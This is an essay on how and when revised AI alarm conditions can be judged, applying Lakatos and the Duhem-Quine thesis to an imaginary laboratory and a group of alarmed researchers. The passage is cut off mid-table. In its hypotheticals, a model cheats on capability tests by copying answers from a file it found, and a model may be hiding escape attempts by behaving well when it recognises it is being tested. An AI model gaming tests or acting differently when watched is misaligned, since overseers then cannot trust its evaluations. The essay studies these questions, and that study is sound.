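# Judging revised criteria for AI alarm in time: Lakatos, hindsight and early warning

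## What it means to revise a condition for alarm

An alarm condition is a result or event that someone states in advance as sufficient reason for alarm or for a named protective step. People who guard against a danger often set such conditions. A dam engineer sets the water level at which people must evacuate the valley, and a doctor tells a patient which symptom means a trip to hospital. The practice is newer and more contested in artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published documents that name a capability and set out what the company will do if a model turns out to have it. Researchers who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe name their own signs, and so do people who find the fear overblown, when pressed to say what would change their minds.

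To revise a condition for alarm is to change the condition, or what counts as meeting it, after relevant evidence has come in. A revision may repair a badly drafted condition, or it may release the people who set the condition from a commitment that has become inconvenient. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) developed a way to tell healthy changes from unhealthy ones in science. But his method takes time, and an alarm is useful only if it comes before the harm.

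### Why people write the condition down first

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, is a useful guide to the practice. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and delays its work if they are not ready. The primer calls the capability a tripwire. In its worked example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person a better than one-in-ten chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon by coaching them, when that person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer with such a model would have to ensure that users could not get that advice from it and that terrorists could not steal it. A developer who could not ensure both should not even store the model.

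One reason to set a condition for alarm early is that people can agree on it without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Those who expect it shortly can sign up in the hope of strong safeguards soon, and those who expect it never to come can sign up because they think the commitment will require little beyond testing. A stated threshold also gives testers a definite question to answer, and it helps a company work out which security staff to hire now, given the year in which it expects the capability. In AI as in other fields, a threshold written before the result is known cannot have been fitted to that result. A revision gives up that protection, which is why revisions attract suspicion even when they are sensible.

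Some conditions are too loose to run this risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that his company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This condition depends on the company's beliefs and has no test attached, so outsiders could not tell when it had been met, and the company would never have to revise it in public.

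### A laboratory changes its test

Suppose an AI laboratory announces in January that it will stop scaling (training ever larger models on ever more computing power) if a model completes, unaided, research tasks that take a skilled person a week. It picks twenty such tasks and sets the threshold at ten. In October, a model completes twelve. The laboratory's staff read the records and report that the model cheated on four of the twelve by copying the answers from a file it had found. That leaves eight legitimate passes, two short of the threshold. The staff conclude that the test was unsound. The laboratory writes a stricter one, with twenty new tasks, answers the model cannot reach and a threshold of fifteen, and continues scaling.

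The laboratory is imaginary, but real ones also change their rules when a model nears a threshold. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 after a model neared one of its thresholds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

On the innocent reading, the laboratory wanted to learn whether a model could do a week's research, and a model that copies answers has not shown that it can. The Carnegie Endowment primer, published before most laboratories had any result to explain away, warns that a model that seems to have a dangerous capability may only be repeating solutions to similar tasks from its training. It also says that many of the tests of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Even the higher mark of fifteen has a rationale, since staff who caught four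 cheated passes may have missed others, and the higher mark leaves some margin for those.

The same facts can also be read as evasion. The staff looked for errors because the model had passed. If it had completed only nine tasks, they might not have searched the records for good work that the graders had wrongly failed. Tests can also underestimate a model, which may show a capability only when testers prompt it differently or give it better tools. A laboratory that checks only unwelcome results will find only the errors it benefits from correcting. Cheating is a reason to move the answers out of the model's reach, but once they are, it is a much weaker reason to raise the pass mark.

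A laboratory may also have a financial reason to revise its condition for alarm. The Carnegie primer describes voluntary commitments as unlikely to keep companies from racing after large commercial opportunities. It also discusses "escape clauses", which let a company drop its commitment if a rival that has made none is close to building more capable models. These clauses are public from the start, but a laboratory that calls its test unsound when its real worry is a rival gets the same benefit without invoking one.

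There is a similar but less tidy dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some who doubted that AGI was near proposed a test for it, then withdrew the test when a model passed. They may have had good reason. Toner, in a newsletter on the uses of the term, notes that the various definitions of AGI once seemed likely to be met at about the same time, but no longer do because the abilities of today's systems are so uneven. Serious people have declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still place it a decade or more away. Someone who used one definition as a proxy for the rest has learned that it is a poor one and has to choose again. *Moving Goalposts*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, grants that people are moving the goalposts and partly blames how badly they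 set the original ones.

Sceptics also accuse others of moving the goalposts. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for current AI, holds that the definition of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he points to a definition he wrote in May 2023 and accuses others of trying to redefine the term or revoke it. The accusation alone therefore does not show which side has moved the goalposts.

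### The alarmed revise too

People who believe the danger is real also revise their conditions. Suppose that in the same January a group of researchers outside the laboratory predicts that any model able to do a week's research unaided will try to copy itself out of its developer's computers. They write that the first such attempt should be enough for governments to halt training. In October the model passes its twelve tasks, and testers watching for an escape attempt see none. The group replies that a model this capable can probably tell when it is being tested and so behaves well. It still considers the danger as great as before, but now holds that proof that a model can recognise a test should be enough for a halt.

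The innocent reading is that a sign can be real even when current instruments can't detect it. Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones as the earth travels round the sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), astronomers looked for nearly three centuries and saw no shift. The shift existed but was too small to measure until 1838, and the astronomers who kept to the theory in the meantime were right.

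However, the group has replaced a prediction that could fail with a belief that is much harder to refute. If an escape attempt shows the danger, and the lack of one shows that the model is clever enough to hide it, then no result of that test can count in favour of safety. The new condition may also provide no new warning, if models could already recognise tests when the group wrote it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, has a milder form of this problem. The writer imagines conditions that someone might have set in 2020, such as an AI that shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. The writer argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause as if they had promised to. The argument has some merit, because people do get used to things that would once have shocked them. But someone who writes the 2020 conditions several years later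 knows which ones have been met, and is likely to remember those.

The group can also defend its prediction with the laboratory's objection to the October test. If the test was unsound, perhaps the model could not do a week's research after all, and the predicted escape attempt was not yet due.

### Lakatos's terms, and how they fit

Karl Popper's philosophy of science is a well-known earlier attempt to make people commit in advance. As Lakatos (1973) explained in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Popper considered a theory scientific if its holder would specify beforehand an observation that would refute it. Lakatos thought that this ignored how scientists behave. They keep theories that the facts contradict, call the contradiction an anomaly, and are often right to do so. He therefore proposed to judge something larger than a single theory.

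Lakatos's unit of appraisal was the research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core of claims that the programme's adherents have decided not to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and adherents need these assumptions to derive observable predictions from it. For Newton's followers, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and the belt included the positions and masses of the planets and the bending of light in the atmosphere. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, they changed something in the belt and kept the laws.

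Researchers may therefore change a programme's protective belt, but the kind of change matters. In his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Lakatos set two requirements. Each new theory in the series must predict some fact that its predecessor gave no reason to expect, and some of these predictions must prove true. A programme that meets both requirements is progressive. It is degenerating if its changes only account for facts already known, or if their new predictions turn out false.

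The usual example is the discovery of Neptune, which *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, applies to arguments about AI progress. Uranus was off its predicted course, so astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found it there. Lakatos's own example of the opposite was Marxism. It predicted that the working class would grow poorer, and he said that when living standards rose, its defenders produced a theory of imperialism to explain the rise.

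Complaints about a faulty test fit this scheme. The chemist William Prout claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and in Lakatos's telling Prout blamed impure samples, so his followers set out to improve purification methods. Lakatos admitted in a footnote that he had tidied the history, and that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies. In Lakatos's version, as in the laboratory's case, the claim is kept and the measurement is blamed.

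The laboratory's hard core is the conviction that it can go on building more capable models and will see danger in time to stop. Its belt holds the assumptions that the twenty tasks amount to a week's research each, that the model could not reach the answers, and that ten is the right mark. The series consists of the January policy, the October policy and whatever comes after. Blaming cheating for the result changes the belt. It implies that the same model, on comparable tasks with the answers out of reach, will complete about eight of twenty instead of twelve. If the laboratory predicts this beforehand and the rerun confirms it, the change is progressive. If instead the laboratory blames cheating in October, easy tasks the next spring and lenient graders after that, and none of these explanations leads to a prediction that comes true, the series is degenerating.

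The alarmed group's hard core is the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will escape its makers' control. The belt contains the group's assumptions about which capability will bring on the first sign, when that will happen, and whether testers would notice. The series is the group's successive warnings. Its reply in October would be progressive if it predicted that disguised tests will catch behaviour that open tests miss, and if they then did.

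Others have chosen a different mapping. *AGI Definitional Chaos and Diagnostic*, also on LessWrong, treats the whole pursuit of AGI as one research programme and its shifting definitions as a symptom of degeneration. On that scale, the imaginary laboratory's new test is one small event among hundreds, whereas it is half of the record if the laboratory alone is the programme.

An alarm condition is partly a decision rule. "We will stop if a model passes" combines a claim that passing is a sign of danger with a promise to stop. In his 1970 essay, Lakatos cites the philosopher John Watkins's caution that a person may reject a doctrine as a statement of fact and still subscribe to it as a prescription. The laboratory could decide that the twelve passes prove nothing and stop anyway, because it said it would. It could also accept that the model has the capability and carry on, because a rival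 is close behind. In that second case the laboratory has changed its promise but not its theory, and Lakatos's test does not apply, because a promise contains no prediction. His terms apply to the factual part of a revision, to claims such as "the model cheated" or "the model is hiding it". Both sides in the example base their revisions on such claims.

When the laboratory publishes its new test, an outsider has the January announcement, the score, the four suspect records and the October text to go on. An honest laboratory and an evasive one could have issued the same documents, just as an honest group and an evasive one could have issued the same restated warning. Can anyone tell, on the day of a revision, whether it is honest or evasive?

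## Lakatos: why a failing programme is recognised only over time

Lakatos, whose own cases came from physics and chemistry, thought that people usually can't tell at the time whether a research programme is failing. The later part of his 1970 essay attacks what he called "instant rationality", the hope that scientists can judge a theory as soon as the evidence is in. Some philosophers who held this hope wanted scientists to prove a theory before publishing it, and others wanted a way to calculate at once how well the evidence supported it. Popper had given up on proof, but as Lakatos read him, he still thought scientists should drop a theory for good as soon as a well-tested result contradicted it.

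Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that this confuses refuting a theory with rejecting it. Kepler had found that the planets move in ellipses, which did not fit Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry them round the sun. Astronomers gave up the whirlpool theory only when Newton offered a better one. A result that contradicts a theory shows that scientists must revise something, but does not by itself show what (the Duhem-Quine thesis). Judging a whole programme therefore takes longer than judging an experiment, and the delay has several causes.

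### A series with occasional successes

Lakatos held that only a series of theories can be scientific or unscientific, and that applying either word to a single theory is a category mistake. A judge therefore has to wait until the series is long enough to show a direction. A reader can tell whether a new version predicts something its predecessor did not, but finding out whether the prediction is true requires tests, which may need instruments that nobody has built yet.

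Lakatos required only that a programme make a new prediction that comes true now and then, not that every version pass its tests. Between successes, a programme may fail repeatedly for a long time, until someone finds the auxiliary assumption that explains the failures. He meant this to leave room for some stubbornness, and quoted with approval Popper's remark that scientists who give up a theory too soon never find out how strong it was.

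Some failures may even be part of the plan. Newton began with one planet moving round a fixed sun, treating both as points. This contradicted his own third law, by which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, but ignored their pull on one another. Next he replaced the points with solid balls, which raised mathematical problems that, according to Lakatos, delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade. He then let the balls spin and, finally, added the forces between planets. Newton must have known that the early versions were false. A critic who compared one of them with the sky would have found errors that Newton already meant to correct. Lakatos called such a plan for developing the protective belt the programme's positive heuristic.

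Lakatos never said how long a run of failures was too long, and Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn criticised him for it. Even on a generous reading, the imaginary laboratory's October revision is too little to judge by. The laboratory could rerun its test within weeks, but one failed prediction would not make the series a degenerating one. That would take several excuses that each proved wrong, which would not happen until well into the following year.

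### Facts that turn out to be new

When a theory first appears, scientists can't always tell whether it predicts anything new. Lakatos's example is Niels Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, and Johann Balmer had already found a formula that fitted them. Bohr supposed that an atom emits light when its electron jumps from one orbit to another, and from this he could derive Balmer's formula. His theory could easily seem to explain an old fact without predicting anything new.

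Lakatos called this a half-truth. Balmer's fact was about lines of light, while Bohr's was about differences in energy between orbits inside the atom. As long as the orbits were speculation, Bohr's claim looked like a restatement of Balmer's. Once Bohr's programme had succeeded elsewhere, physicists could rely on it to interpret spectra, and the claim about energies then counted as a discovery in its own right.

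The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, took longer to succeed. Its rival dealt only in measurable quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and for decades seemed to be ahead. The kinetic theory overtook it in 1905, when Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used molecular motion to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, which scientists had known about for nearly a century. What had looked like a speculative redescription of familiar facts about heat turned out to be a discovery about atoms. A careful critic in 1900 could well have called the programme empty, and closer reading would not have changed that judgement, because the facts became new only through the theory's later success.

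Lakatos concluded that scientists should shelter a young programme from a powerful established rival for a while, provided that the young programme would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. This made his standards more lenient, and he acknowledged that readers might suspect him of softening them until they allowed anything.

### Waiting for a rival

A plainly degenerating programme may have no replacement. Lakatos thought that scientists have an objective reason to eliminate a programme when a rival explains that programme's past successes and also predicts new facts. Until then, a contrary result counts only as an anomaly.

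The standard case is Mercury. Its orbit's closest point to the sun shifts slowly, in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers knew this for decades and grouped it with other unsolved problems. It became a famous refutation of Newton only when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Similarly, Newton claimed Kepler's ellipses as decisive evidence against Descartes, but scientists in general took about a hundred years to agree.

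The physicists involved did not think that the 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had disposed of the ether, the medium through which they thought light travelled, though a textbook might say it had. In 1881 Michelson had looked for the ether wind that the earth's motion ought to produce, found none, and announced that he had refuted Augustin Fresnel's ether theory in favour of George Stokes's. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated, and that Fresnel's theory implied only half the effect Michelson had expected. Michelson and Morley repeated the experiment in 1887 and again found practically nothing. Lorentz replied that bodies change their dimensions as they move through the ether, which would hide the wind.

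In 1897 Michelson tried again on mountain tops, where Stokes's theory predicted a wind, and found none. He decided that Stokes was wrong after all and adopted the theory he had twice claimed to refute. He received the 1907 Nobel Prize for his precision instruments, and neither the presentation speeches nor his own lecture mentioned the 1887 experiment. Scientists came to regard it as the great negative experiment in the history of science about twenty-five years after it was done, by which time Einstein's programme had explained it along with much else.

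No one can predict when a rival programme will arrive. Bohr's atomic programme ran into trouble in the 1920s, as its adherents added one makeshift assumption after another. Louis de Broglie published the first version of wave mechanics, which replaced it, in 1924. Lakatos considered the timing a coincidence, and wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published ten years earlier. On this account, a critic who thinks the imaginary laboratory's policies are degenerating needs a better theory of when models become dangerous, some of whose own predictions have come true, as well as a list of the policies' failures.

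Lakatos may not have applied this condition to every programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his remarks on Marxism suggest that people may give up a thoroughly degenerate programme even when no progressive rival exists. That would remove one cause of delay, but only for programmes whose record is already very long and very bad.

### Programmes that recover

A programme can also degenerate, or seem to, and then recover. Lakatos's most striking example is Prout's 1815 claim that atomic weights are whole numbers, because the case against it was so strong. Chlorine came out at about 35.5 however carefully chemists purified it. Prout's followers partly succeeded in overthrowing the purification methods of their day, but several atomic weights still did not fit the claim. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had made some of the best measurements, concluded that the theory was without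 foundation. Jean de Marignac at once objected that the methods could be imperfect even if the measurements were exact. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, but the detailed theories he built on this idea turned out to be false.

Crookes's idea itself was right. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy's school established that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of such forms. Stas had gone wrong by assuming, as Prout's defenders did, that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. The correction came from a distant line of research that the chemists working on Prout's problem could not have been expected to follow. Soddy later compared their life's work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more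 or less empty.

Lakatos held that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This is easier to accept for Prout's programme than for programmes in general, because Lakatos picked most of his cases from successful science, where people remember the programmes that recovered. His cases show that a programme can recover after a century, but not how often this happens. Most programmes that looked as bad as Prout's did in 1860 may really have been that bad.

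One case embarrassed Lakatos's own school. In *Progress and degeneration in the 'IQ debate' (I)* (1974), his follower Peter Urbach compared two programmes that tried to explain why some groups score higher than others on intelligence tests, one by environment and the other by heredity. Lakatos encouraged the work and collaborated on it. Urbach judged the environmentalist programme to be degenerating by comparison with its rival. Jack Tizard commented on this verdict in the same journal in *Progress and Degeneration in the 'IQ Debate'* (1976).

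In 1987 James Flynn reported massive gains in IQ scores from one generation to the next in fourteen countries. The higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the difference. Flynn's result showed that environment can produce very large differences between groups. This removed the presumption that such large gaps between groups living at the same time must be hereditary, though it did not by itself establish the cause of every gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a dramatic reversal, which put the supposedly degenerate environmentalist programme into the lead after only thirteen years.

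Lakatos's method allows for reversals, and Urbach could have said that he had only reported how the two programmes stood in 1974. Even so, this case counts more strongly against quick verdicts than Prout's does, because Urbach had Lakatos's help, years of published research and two well-developed rivals to compare. The gains Flynn reported spanned generations, so they must already have been under way when Urbach wrote.

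An early verdict can also be right before there are good grounds for it. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons emitted by certain radioactive nuclei had a continuous range of energies, and by the 1920s some energy seemed to be missing. Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in such processes. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried the energy away, and Enrico Fermi developed this into a theory in 1933–34. By 1936 Fermi's theory had produced no new fact and conflicted with some of the available data. Bohr nevertheless publicly supported it that year, after further experiments had revived the argument about conservation.

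Lakatos considered this premature, and said that later developments had spared Bohr a humiliation. He doubted that anyone could say whether Fermi's programme was progressive, even between 1936 and 1950. Bohr evidently saw something that Lakatos's criteria did not capture, perhaps because he knew how well the new quantum physics was doing in neighbouring fields. But in 1936 an outsider could not have told Bohr's judgement from a lucky guess.

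### What can be judged at once

Lakatos thought critics could object immediately to a change that adds no testable content. When Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, Descartes's followers tried to reinterpret gravity as the effect of hidden mechanisms acting by contact. Lakatos would have counted this as good science if it had led to new predictions, but it led to none, so he called it a mere linguistic exercise.

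The same objection would apply to the alarmed researchers if they replied in October only that the model was clever enough to hide its intentions. It would also apply to the laboratory if it called the test unsound without saying what a sound test would show. Anyone could raise either objection immediately, without knowing what the people involved were thinking.

Scientists often call a suspect change ad hoc, meaning that someone made it up for the occasion. Lakatos found that they used the phrase for three different faults.

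| Lakatos's label | The fault | His example | When a critic can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc₁ | The change predicts no new fact. | Galileo's theory that earthly objects naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that earlier theories had allowed | On reading it |
| Ad hoc₂ | The change predicts new facts, but none of them proves true. | The theory of radiation that Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924 | After the tests |
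| Ad hoc₃ | The change may predict new facts correctly, but it is a patch that does not follow from the programme's plan. | Max Planck's first formula for the radiation of hot bodies, from 1900 | On reading it, if the plan is on record |

A clear positive heuristic makes the last of these faults visible early. Newton's plan already called for bulkier planets and mutual attractions, so those changes were not patches when he made them. But when Bohr's formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, his followers replaced the term m² with m(m+1) for no better reason than that it fitted the facts. The laboratory's new pass mark of fifteen may be a similar patch. Its explanation that the model copied answers is easier to defend, since the Carnegie Endowment's primer had already warned of this kind of error. If the laboratory had written in January that it would discount copied answers, the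 October correction would have been part of its plan.

Few efforts to define danger signs in AI have a plan as clear as Newton's. Lakatos distinguished mature science, in which researchers anticipate the assumptions they will need next, from immature science, which proceeds by patching. He placed much of the social psychology of his day in the second group, and research on dangerous capabilities probably belongs there too. Nearly every revision in such a field will look like a patch, so calling a revision a patch does little to separate honest revisions from evasive ones.

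Even in physics, an idea given this label can prove fruitful. Planck knew his formula was an isolated guess that happened to match the measurements. He began looking for its physical meaning the day he wrote it down, and that search led to quantum theory.

Scientists can also often choose quickly between successive versions of one programme. The versions share a hard core and usually the same assumptions about measurement, so an experiment for which they predict different results can settle which is better. Lakatos called this only relatively routine, because the losing side may still appeal. An appeal can also be quick. The losing side asks the experimenters to spell out an assumption that everyone had taken for granted, and sometimes the assumption collapses as soon as they state it.

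The laboratory's two policies are successive versions of this kind. A rerun with the answers out of reach would favour one of them and settle the question about cheating, but it would not affect the hard core that both versions share.

Lakatos admitted that an unrelated prediction could satisfy the demand for new content. A laboratory that announced a stricter test and also correctly forecast the speed of its next model would have added testable content without improving the revision. He conceded that the addition must be connected to the rest of the theory by more than the word "and", and that deciding what belongs together takes some judgement.

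### How far late novelty undercuts the quick verdicts

Two of these quick objections depend on seeing whether a change predicts anything new. Lakatos at first assumed that this was always possible, but he withdrew the assumption later in the same essay because of cases such as Bohr's, where the novelty of a fact became visible only after a long time. He also noted that the same theories and evidence may count as progressive or degenerating depending on the order in which they arrive.

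Experts have misjudged whether a change could be tested even when the tests had already been done. George FitzGerald, like Lorentz, suggested that bodies contract as they move through the ether. In 1934 Popper used this as an example of a rescue that could not be tested independently. But Frederick Trouton, Lord Rayleigh and DeWitt Brace had already tested FitzGerald's version and refuted it. In Lakatos's terms it was ad hoc₂, and Popper had taken it for ad hoc₁. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out the mistake in 1959, and Popper admitted it. Lorentz had also thought his own version was impossible to test, because nobody knew enough about the forces between molecules. A change that a critic calls untestable may have testable consequences that nobody has worked out yet, or that the critic has not heard of.

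Novelty that is recognised late can overturn mainly verdicts against a programme. With both Bohr's programme and the kinetic theory, what looked like old facts in new words turned out to be more than that. This is much less likely to happen with a prediction of a particular observation that nobody has yet made. The prediction may prove false or irrelevant, but everyone can see at the time that it is a prediction.

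An amendment by Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar reduces the delay in another way. Under Lakatos's original definition of a new fact, general relativity gained nothing by explaining Mercury's movement, because astronomers already knew about it. Zahar proposed that a known fact may also count as new if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos accepted this in a paper he wrote with Zahar, published in 1976 after Lakatos's death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein designed his theory to solve other problems, and the result about Mercury was an unexpected by-product of Karl Schwarzschild's calculations. Under Zahar's definition, the result therefore counts in the theory's favour.

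Under Zahar's rule, a critic can ask what a theory was built to explain instead of waiting to see what becomes of it. In principle, this question can be answered on the day of publication, but the evidence is in the notebooks, drafts and memories of the people being judged. If the laboratory had suspected before October that the model could reach its answer file, its explanation of the twelve passes would deserve more credit than if it began to look only after seeing the score. An outsider would have to take the laboratory's word for which of these happened, unless it had kept a dated record and was willing to show it.

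Late novelty therefore causes little trouble for a revision about a specific test, because the fact in dispute is usually a future score. It causes more when someone reinterprets results that are already in. The alarmed researchers say that a model's good behaviour under observation shows that it can recognise a test. In October this claim may be no better than the Cartesian account of gravity, since it fits the known behaviour and predicts nothing else. Or, like the kinetic theory before 1905, it may describe something real that nobody can yet detect. In either case, it would be correct to object that the claim has no testable content so far. The researchers could answer that objection immediately by stating what they expect a disguised test to find.

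## The Duhem-Quine thesis: why any single revision can be defended

Even if all the evidence about the imaginary laboratory's October test were in, and no later discovery were needed to interpret it, logic would still not settle whether the laboratory was right to blame its test. The Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, holds that evidence tests claims only in groups, so a failed prediction does not show which claim in the group to give up.

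Before the test, the laboratory believed that its model could not do a week's research unaided. Call this belief T. T alone implies nothing about a score out of twenty. To get a prediction, the staff also needed the auxiliary assumptions in their protective belt, such as that the model could not reach the answers. Call these A₁ to Aₙ, and the predicted score of fewer than ten O. The argument then runs:

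- If T and A₁ to Aₙ are all true, O will happen.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore T and A₁ to Aₙ are not all true.

The argument is valid, but it proves only that at least one item on the list is false. The laboratory can restore consistency by dropping any of them. It can drop T and sound the alarm, or keep T and decide that the answers were within reach.

Lakatos illustrated the point, in the appendix to his 1970 essay, with a thread that can supposedly bear only one pound. Someone hangs a two-pound iron weight on it, and it does not break. Perhaps a hidden magnet in the ceiling held the weight up, or dampness made the thread stronger. The scales may have been wrong. The thread may even have broken, but the professor's assistants disliked his politics and saw his theories refuted whatever happened. Or perhaps it was not a thread but a "superthread", which never breaks. Lakatos remarked that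 he could go on indefinitely.

These defences are not equally good. Anyone can weigh the iron again or look for the magnet, but the superthread defence only changes the meaning of a word. All of them are equally acceptable logically, because each removes the contradiction.

Lakatos also clarified how much a failed prediction puts in doubt. The result contradicts only the premises used to derive the prediction, and that list is finite. The magnet came in only afterwards, as part of a replacement for one of those premises. If the laboratory had written down all its assumptions in January, then in October an outsider would have a short list of what might be at fault, but the laboratory could still think up any number of replacements.

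### Duhem on physics, Quine on everything

Duhem published his version of the thesis, which he applied to physics, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* in 1906. Physicists rely on theories about their instruments whenever they take a reading, so they cannot test a hypothesis alone. One of his examples was the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. In Duhem's view, this showed that at least one of the hypotheses behind the prediction was wrong, but a stubborn defender could have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed a different hypothesis. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long supported the particle theory, gave it up. He was not logically required to, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

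Duhem relied on this good sense to settle such cases. He admitted that it is vague and does not come to everyone at the same time, so physicists may argue for a long time before one side's position starts to look unreasonable. Even then the dispute may not be settled. Lakatos noted that several nineteenth-century measurements of the speed of light seemed to disprove the particle theory, but that this conclusion turned out to be mistaken in light of relativity.

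Quine's version, in his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", covers all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. He held that beliefs are tested against observation "as a corporate body", a phrase that Gershman (2019) quotes in a psychological study of how people protect their theories. Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change their other beliefs drastically enough, and that for the same reason no statement is safe from revision.

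When Duhem's version is applied to an alarm condition, the laboratory can question its measuring equipment, such as the tasks, the graders and the computer that held the answer file. On Quine's version, it can also question what "research" and "unaided" mean. A laboratory that decided in October that a model which can search the internet is not working unaided would then be making the same kind of adjustment as one that corrected a grading error.

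### The weak and the strong reading

Lakatos thought that people had conflated two readings of the Duhem-Quine thesis with very different consequences. The weak reading says that an observation cannot directly refute one chosen claim, and that it is logically possible to adjust the rest of science in indefinitely many ways. Lakatos considered this trivially true and thought that Duhem had claimed no more. The strong reading says that there is no rational rule for choosing among the possible adjustments. Lakatos rejected this reading and thought that Quine came very close to holding it.

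Lakatos may have been unfair to Quine, who had said that when people adjust their beliefs rationally, the considerations guiding them are pragmatic. Lakatos took "pragmatic" to mean psychological comfort. But Quine also mentioned simplicity and a preference for disturbing existing beliefs as little as possible, and these could serve as loose rules for choosing between revisions.

Only the strong reading rules out a rational choice between revisions. Someone who accepts the weak reading can agree that the laboratory's October explanation fits every known fact and still think it more reasonable to give up T. Some people argue that because the laboratory could always have blamed the test, nobody can judge whether it should have. That conclusion follows only from the strong reading, but the people who draw it usually give grounds only for the weak one.

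Lakatos's rule for choosing was to ask whether the replacement is progressive. He accepted that the more creative of two competing teams is likely to win, and that a brilliant school with rich backers could push almost any fantastic programme ahead. A leading AI laboratory has the talent and the money, and can run as many experiments on its model as it likes. Its outside critics usually have less of all three. A laboratory that looks hard enough may well find some confirmed prediction to attach to its preferred explanation, even if that explanation is no closer to the truth.

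### Possible and reasonable defences

Adolf Grünbaum attacked the thesis around 1960. He argued that when a result conflicts with a theory, there is no guarantee that some replacement assumption, together with the theory, will imply the result, unless trivial replacements are allowed. For example, someone can keep claiming that ordinary buttermilk is highly poisonous by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Lakatos's superthread is a defence of the same kind, and so are some redefinitions of artificial general intelligence.

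Grünbaum at first held that scientists can sometimes establish that a particular hypothesis is false. Feyerabend, Larry Laudan and others criticised this, and by 1969 he had modified it. As Lakatos quotes him, scientists can sometimes show that a hypothesis is false "to all scientific intents and purposes", though not beyond any possibility of later rehabilitation. Lakatos mocked him for this retreat, since Grünbaum now needed a theory of probability to show that the background assumptions were reliable enough to support the verdict. But someone judging the laboratory needs only the weaker claim, because nobody asks a safety team to prove that no future discovery could clear the model.

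Laudan objected in 1965 that Grünbaum had attacked a stronger claim than Duhem's, since Duhem denied only that an experiment could refute a single hypothesis conclusively. Laudan later concluded more generally that being able to hold on to a statement whatever happens does not show that it is reasonable to do so. The laboratory could explain its twelve passes by supposing that a computer fault had changed the scores. That is possible, but it would be a poor explanation given four records that show the model copying from a file. The question is how much better one defence is than another, and whether anyone can quantify the difference.

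### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayesian philosophers try to answer this by treating a person's confidence in a claim as a probability. After a result comes in, they multiply the probability of each possible state of affairs by how likely the result would be in that state, then rescale the products to add up to one. A claim becomes more probable if the result was more likely under it than under its rivals.

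Jon Dorling applied Bayesian reasoning to Duhem's problem in 1979, using an episode from astronomy. The moon appears to speed up very slowly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this effect from Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers barely lost confidence in Newton and instead gave up the assumption that disturbances such as tidal friction were too small to matter. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) restates the case. An astronomer who gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about disturbances 0.6 should, after the conflict, lower the first only to about 0.897 but the second to about 0.003. Keeping Newton's theory was therefore sound reasoning, even if it might look dogmatic.

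The laboratory's case can start from the same two figures, a probability of 0.9 that the model lacks the capability (T) and 0.6 that the test is sound (A). Suppose T and A are independent. A model that lacks the capability never passes a sound test and passes an unsound test half the time. A model that has the capability passes nine times in ten, whether or not the test is sound.

| State of affairs | Probability before the test | Chance of a pass | Product | Probability after a pass |
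|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the capability, test sound | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model lacks the capability, test unsound | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Model has the capability, test sound | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.20 |
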